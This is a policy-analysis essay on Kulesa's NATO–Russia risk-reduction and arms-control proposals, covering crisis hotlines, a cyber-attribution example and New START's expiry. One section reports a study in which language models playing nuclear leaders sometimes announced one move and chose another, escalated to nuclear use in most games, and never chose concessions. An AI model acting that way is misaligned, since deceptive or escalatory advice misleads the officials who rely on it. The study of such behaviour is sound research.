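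Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, adds that Russian and Western strategists mean different things by deterrence. The English word suggests threatening a response, while the Russian *sderzhivanie* is closer to "holding back" and can include acting first to restrain an opponent. If Russia moved missiles forward to keep NATO out of a crisis, software built on Western assumptions might classify the move as preparation for an attack. Zatsepina makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions, and human analysts already make this kind of mistake. She argues more convincingly that, because governments have kept many nuclear near-misses secret, there would be few real examples for training a system to recognise false alarms.

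Some of the researchers Zatsepina discusses think AI could make deterrence more stable by improving threat detection or by letting leaders practise for a crisis. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rarely exist. These conditions are too strict, since a country doesn't need to trust its rival to use software that catches faults in its own radar.

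### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash (all since superseded), play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only the affected side knew that this was an accident.

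Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and threats, in 95 percent of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The accident rule caused it twice, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

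Twelve of the games had a deadline, the turn on which the side that was behind would lose. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six without. This fits the fear that a leader who expects to be defeated by a certain date will gamble. It does not support the separate argument about decision time, because the models were not short of time to think. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story.

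A game with a winner may reward aggression in a way that a real crisis does not, and a model playing it does not risk losing a city. No government has announced that it will let a language model decide on nuclear war, and according to SIPRI, just over half of the nuclear-armed states have explicitly said that they intend to keep humans in control. Payne's results are more relevant to the use of models for advice. A staff officer who asked one of these models for options in a crisis might receive a list without concessions and not notice that they were missing.

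### Whether the risks are exaggerated

Ellison and colleagues write that the debate about emerging technologies and nuclear weapons is often "both alarmist and unspecific", though they think some of the risks are real. To be more specific, they asked 25 specialists to rate the effect of five technologies on stability, from 1 to 5, for each of eight military tasks. The table shows the share who answered 4 or 5 for four of those tasks. It leaves out lasers and other directed-energy weapons, for which that share never exceeded 38 percent.

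| Military task | Hypersonic weapons | Cyber | Space systems | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disarming first strike | 68% | 24% | 62% | 24% |
| Disrupting targeting and analysis | 16% | 52% | 81% | 66% |
| Disrupting communications | 24% | 81% | 85% | 42% |
| Delegating launch authority | 0% | 19% | 19% | 42% |

In the survey, specialists associated hypersonic weapons with a first strike, and AI mainly with confusing an enemy's command system. Kulesa's lists put these two dangers side by side, which hides the difference between them. The figures are rough, because a single respondent could change a result by four or five percentage points. Several of the percentages cannot come from 25 answers, so some people evidently skipped questions. The survey also measures specialists' beliefs, which may reflect an alarmist debate.

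Ellison and colleagues, writing mainly about China, give some evidence that it does. In closed meetings, senior American officials working on defence and export controls could not name any Chinese military AI programme behind their concerns about stability. The report finds it plausible that companies hoping to sell AI to the Pentagon have helped to inflate the threat. But fear of a weapon that doesn't exist can still be dangerous if it leads a government to put its missiles on higher alert.

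One could go further and argue that politics causes the instability and that weapons matter only between enemies. British submarines could destroy American cities, yet nobody in Washington plans for such an attack. Kulesa's account of the political causes supports this view, since no technology forced Russia to attack Ukraine or break its agreements. But Kulesa also writes that some American, Russian and Chinese nuclear programmes "would be happening anyway, regardless of the state of arms control". He thinks the same is true of research into the strategic uses of precise conventional weapons, autonomous systems and AI.

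The history of missile defence supports Kulesa's argument. From 1972 the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 the Bush administration announced that the United States would leave it, citing possible attacks by North Korea, Iran or Iraq. The American missile defence programme went ahead despite the treaty and fairly good relations with Moscow at the time. Kulesa accepts that mutual fear affects weapons programmes, and this decision was political too. But it concerned countries other than Russia, so friendlier relations between Washington and Moscow would not have been enough to prevent a defence that Russia came to see as a threat.

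## What he proposed to reduce the risk

In most of his proposals, Kulesa assumed that NATO and Russia would remain hostile for years and tried to make that hostility less dangerous. He and his co-authors thought Russia was unlikely to leave Crimea and NATO was unlikely to stop enlarging, so these proposals did not depend on either. They concentrated on smaller matters, such as who should call whom after a mid-air collision.

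### Regular contact between the militaries

In 2017 Kulesa and Shetty proposed a NATO–Russia Military Crisis Management Group. The chairman of NATO's Military Committee or the alliance's top commander would lead it with the chief of the Russian general staff. Their officers would explain their plans, raise concerns and work out how to avoid incidents. Kulesa and Shetty were adding detail to an idea from an open letter by four former officials and politicians, including the former American senator Sam Nunn and the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov.

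They wanted the group to sit outside the NATO-Russia Council, so that NATO could join without reversing its 2014 decision to suspend practical cooperation. But regular meetings of officers to compare plans are still practical cooperation, so an ally that objected to them in the Council would probably have objected to them elsewhere.

By 2019 Kubiak, Kulesa and the rest of the joint team were again making proposals for the Council. They wanted its ambassadors to meet every two or three months on fixed dates, because diplomats had to negotiate the date and agenda of each meeting, and urgent questions could go unasked. They also wanted Russia to send an ambassador again.

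The European Leadership Network had warned in 2018 that crisis management could not depend on the Council as it stood. The 2019 team also proposed more military channels. NATO's top commander already spoke occasionally to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff. Under their proposal, the chairman of NATO's Military Committee would open a second line to Gerasimov for less urgent matters, such as doctrine and new weapons. Both lines could fail at once if Gerasimov was unavailable or under orders not to talk.

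The team also proposed table-top exercises, in which players talk through an imagined crisis. Retired officers and aviation experts from both sides would work through an air collision and report to the Council, which might draw up a code of conduct. Other exercises would cover how a larger crisis could escalate. These could have modestly tested one of Kulesa's own assumptions by showing whether Russian players mistook early reinforcements for an attack.

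Because talks take time, the European Leadership Network wanted NATO and Russia to build crisis management into their military plans, so that the need to react fast would not override everything else. NATO would give up valuable time by doing this, because any pause for diplomacy delays its reinforcements.

Kulesa and Shetty also asked Washington and Moscow to keep the arrangement that helped their aircraft avoid each other in Syria, where their forces were operating close together. They wanted the two presidents to repeat the 1985 declaration by Reagan and Gorbachev that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and to take a significant number of long-range missiles off prompt-launch status. Leaders would then be under less pressure to act on a false warning. The drawback is that a country putting its missiles back on alert in a crisis would look as if it meant to use them.

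### A cyber attack with the wrong suspect

NATO and Russia already had a military hotline in 2019, and Kubiak's team wanted them to use it for serious cyber incidents too. A separate line would have suited such technical conversations better, but the team doubted that the two sides could set one up. Instead, NATO and Russia would agree in advance to use the existing line and keep specialists ready to advise. The aim was to stop a government from retaliating against the wrong target after a cyberattack.

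Suppose a criminal gang shuts down the computers of a Lithuanian port while NATO is unloading tanks there. The gang's code resembles code that Russian military hackers have used. NATO's analysts estimate a 60 percent chance that Moscow ordered the attack, and some allies want to hit a Russian military network that night.

A NATO officer calls the Russian general staff and describes what has happened. The Russian officer denies responsibility, but NATO learns nothing from this because he would do so whether or not his government was guilty. The specialists then join the call, and NATO's give the addresses of two servers in Russia that are controlling the attack. Within an hour the Russians shut them down and hand over their records. If an innocent Russia would do this half the time and a guilty one only one time in ten, NATO's estimate of the chance that Russia is guilty should fall from 60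 percent to about 23 percent. NATO would still have plenty of reason for suspicion, but it would also have a good reason to wait until morning.

The hotline is therefore only as useful as the evidence the two sides are willing to exchange. NATO would have to reveal some of what it knew about the intrusion, and if Russia was responsible, its hackers would learn how NATO had detected them.

As a later step, the team proposed a Council working group on cybersecurity. It would start with a shared glossary, and each side would explain how it decides who is behind an attack. The two sides could also work towards a ban on cyber attacks against command and control systems. Entanglement would make such a ban hard to draft. A ban covering only purely nuclear systems would leave out a ground station that serves both missile defence and nuclear warning, while one covering every military command system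 would forbid attacks that both sides would probably want to make in a conventional war.

### Why there were two menus

The team put the hotline in a "basic" menu for immediate use and the cyber working group in an "enhanced" one that needed a better political climate. NATO acts by consensus, so a single ally can block a proposal, and the alliance had in effect decided not to revive the Council's working groups. Using an existing telephone line for a new purpose did not conflict with that decision. The team hoped that the basic steps would make the enhanced ones somewhat easier politically.

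The basic menu also included a task for each side. NATO should decide what it meant by "no business as usual" with Russia, since allies could use the phrase to reject almost any contact. Russia should answer questions about its exercises properly if it wanted anyone to take its offers of dialogue seriously.

The enhanced menu contained most of the steps that would have changed military activity. NATO had promised in 1997 not to station "substantial combat forces" permanently in its new member states, and Russia had made parallel promises about Kaliningrad and Pskov. The team wanted the two sides to agree on what these promises meant. It also proposed that Russia disclose more about its tactical nuclear weapons and that NATO promise not to bring more countries into nuclear sharing, under which some European allies host American bombs. The last step was a zone on both sides of the border with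 fewer or more transparent military activities. The team thought this would do the most for stability and be the hardest to achieve.

### Five futures for arms control

In his January 2020 paper, when New START had a year left to run, Kulesa described five directions that arms control could take.

One option was for Washington and Moscow to extend New START and perhaps follow it with a similar treaty at lower numbers. In 2013, Barack Obama had suggested a cut of one third, which would have left each side with about 1,030 warheads. Inspections would continue, but there would still be no limit on Russia's tactical weapons.

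A broader treaty could close that gap with a single ceiling for all warheads, and it might also cover missile defence and precise conventional missiles. The Trump administration wanted to include China, but China had already refused, and the old two-country model was hard to extend to other countries.

Kulesa did not expect an immediate arms race if the treaties lapsed. More weapons would be expensive, so the United States and Russia would probably at first keep roughly what they had, and he thought China was unlikely to race for parity. Over time, though, as officials and officers on the two sides met less often, they would find it easier to believe the worst about each other's plans.

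Governments could also practise arms control without treaties, through political declarations, codes of conduct and voluntary restraint. This avoids long negotiations and uncertain ratification, and it suits a world with many nuclear powers and entangled weapons. In 1991 and 1992 the American, Soviet and Russian presidents pledged without a treaty to withdraw or destroy many tactical nuclear weapons, and large numbers left Europe. But nobody could verify the promises, and governments still argue about whether Russia kept them. Kulesa considered such a system fragile because it depends on leaders trusting each other and on their successors keeping the same policy.

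The last possibility was a new arms control agenda covering military AI, autonomous systems, hypersonic weapons, missile defence, long-range conventional missiles, space weapons and some uses of cyber operations. Kulesa expected different groups of countries to make separate agreements, binding where possible, rather than one treaty covering everything. The obligations could be unequal. For example, Russia might limit its hypersonic gliders in return for a limit on American interceptors, with the two limits set at quite different numbers. The governments would first have to agree on which weapons mattered, and Poland may consider a missile strategic when the United States does not.

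Kulesa also doubted that anyone could verify limits on AI or cyber capabilities, either because of the nature of the technology or because states want to protect an advantage. He did not go into detail, but one difficulty is that, although inspectors can count missiles, they cannot tell from the outside of a drone whether its software chooses targets. The drone's owner could also change the software after they left. Another difficulty is that a cyber weapon often relies on a flaw the victim has not noticed, so showing it to the victim's inspectors would make it useless.

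Rules about conduct may work better than limits on capability. Nobody could prove that Russia had no tools for attacking American command systems, but American technicians might catch Russia using them. This partly supports the ban proposed in 2019, though a state that found foreign code in its systems would still have to work out whose it was.

### What Europeans could do

Kulesa thought only the new agenda would give European governments much influence. In the other futures, Washington and Moscow would decide nearly everything. But Europeans had some leverage, because France and Britain have nuclear weapons and other allies can refuse to host American ones. France and Britain might offer to join the next treaty negotiations if New START survived. European allies might also threaten to accept American intermediate-range missiles unless Russia withdrew its own.

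A more radical option was a separate European deal, under which Russia would move its missiles out of its European territory and European allies would promise that NATO would not deploy American ones. Kulesa judged an independent EU policy unrealistic because many members would not risk their ties with Washington and the EU would have had to build its expertise in nuclear negotiations almost from nothing.

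He therefore recommended that Europeans develop ideas for reducing nuclear risks, discuss how to press Washington and Moscow, and take the lead on space, missile proliferation and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The ban is hard to reconcile with his doubts about verification. It could still establish a norm, but a government that feared others would cheat would want more than that before giving up such weapons.

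### Whether talking rewards Russia

Critics object that making agreements with a state that has broken earlier ones rewards it for breaking them. Kubiak's team replied that managing a risk is not a concession. Talking to an opponent does not mean accepting its arguments, and the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated at the height of the Cold War while remaining adversaries. Each side also expected to outlast the other, so each had an interest in keeping the contest safe and cheap in the meantime.

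This argument is convincing for a hotline. In March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, the American and Russian militaries opened a line to avoid clashes, and nobody took it as approval of the war. But the team was too confident in claiming that the public would see dialogue as a reward only if somebody made the mistake of presenting it as one, because NATO cannot control how Moscow presents a meeting.

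A more serious objection to treaties is that Russia can threaten to leave them. When Vladimir Putin suspended New START in February 2023, *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty* (2023), published by Kulesa's institute, PISM, interpreted the move as an attempt to force concessions over Ukraine by threatening an arms race. The more one side values an agreement, the more the other can hope to gain by threatening it. But the suspension did not stop Western aid to Ukraine, so the threat achieved little in this case.

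### What became of the proposals

Governments carried out two of the main proposals before Russia invaded Ukraine. Washington and Moscow extended New START in 2021. In January 2022 the leaders of the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain affirmed that nuclear war cannot be won, a broader version of the declaration Kulesa and Shetty had wanted. The invasion came the following month, as reported in WABE's *What happens now after Russia suspends the last nuclear arms treaty*. The regular talks among the five powers then stopped, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The declaration did not forbid conventional war, but it evidently failed to stop Putin from making nuclear threats.

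The NATO-Russia Council fared no better. In October 2021 Russia suspended its mission to NATO after the alliance expelled eight of the mission's members. The Council met in January 2022 to discuss Russian demands for security guarantees, then did not meet again in the next three years. The Arms Control Association (2022) thought the proposals exchanged that winter had left room for negotiation on some points, despite Moscow's unacceptable demand that NATO never admit Ukraine. Kulesa and his colleagues had proposed more regular meetings to deal with misunderstandings, and these would hardly have prevented the war, since Putin had a diplomatic channel and chose to invade anyway.

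New START lasted a little longer. Data exchanges ended in 2023, but both governments said they would keep to its limits, as the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs notes. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired. According to Re: Russia's *The Last Ray of a Bygone Era* (2025), Washington showed no interest, partly because it now regarded China as the nuclear superpower of the future. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 brought about the future without treaties that Kulesa had described.

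His forecast about China now looks doubtful. SIPRI estimates that China's arsenal grew from 300 to 600 warheads in five years, and American intelligence expects it to reach 1,500 by 2035, according to RUSI's *New START Expiry*. To reach that number, China would have to add about 90 warheads a year instead of 60. Its arsenal would still be smaller than the full American and Russian stockpiles, which include warheads in storage, but close to the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed. PISM sees no direct short-term change in Europe's military situation from the treaty's expiry, because the treaty never covered Russia's shorter-range weapons.

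Russia has since moved away from the restraint on those weapons proposed in 2019. Bunde, Davis and colleagues (2026) report in *Mind the Deterrence Gap* that Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine in November 2024 and later claimed to have deployed it in Belarus. Russia's November 2024 nuclear doctrine no longer lists compliance with arms control commitments among the principles of deterrence.

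Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons have made somewhat more progress, although the proposals of 2017 to 2020 did not include one. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but Russia was not part of that agreement. Such a pledge is the kind of non-treaty arms control Kulesa described. It also has the weakness he expected, because no inspector can check how a president would receive advice in the last ten minutes before a decision.

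### His writing on deterrence since 2022

Kulesa has written more about deterrence in recent years. In February 2025 he was one of six contributors to a Carnegie Endowment forum on Europe's nuclear deterrence and Donald Trump. In *Forum*, Kühn, Fayet and colleagues (2025) called for closer coordination between Berlin, London and Paris. A year later he and ten others wrote *Mind the Deterrence Gap*, which compares five ways for Europe to deter Russia if American protection becomes unreliable. Bunde and colleagues think none of the five is good, and that relying on the United States remains the most credible option in the short term. They worry that Russia might doubt Europe's will to respond, whereas much of Kulesa's earlier work was about Russia seeing an attack where none was coming. They share that earlier concern too, and warn that nuclear escalation would be most likely if Moscow came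 to believe that war with NATO was inevitable, or if NATO's conventional strikes threatened Russia's nuclear forces.

In an April 2026 commentary in *European perspectives on the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Kulesa (2026) wrote about Poland's approach to the review conference of the treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He expected Poland to support new arms control talks, preferably ones that include China and cover tactical weapons. Poland's immediate goal, he wrote, was to reduce nuclear risks, partly through more openness about stockpiles. He does not mention AI. The commentary mostly describes Polish policy, so it is weak evidence of his own preferences.

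He makes one judgement of his own, that undermining the treaty would not be in Poland's interest, although Polish leaders have begun to talk about nuclear options. He also reports, without objecting, that Poland is interested in joining NATO's nuclear sharing. In 2019 he endorsed the idea that NATO might promise not to extend nuclear sharing to more countries. He has not contradicted himself, because that promise was to be part of an exchange with Russia in a better political climate, though the exchange is no longer on offer.
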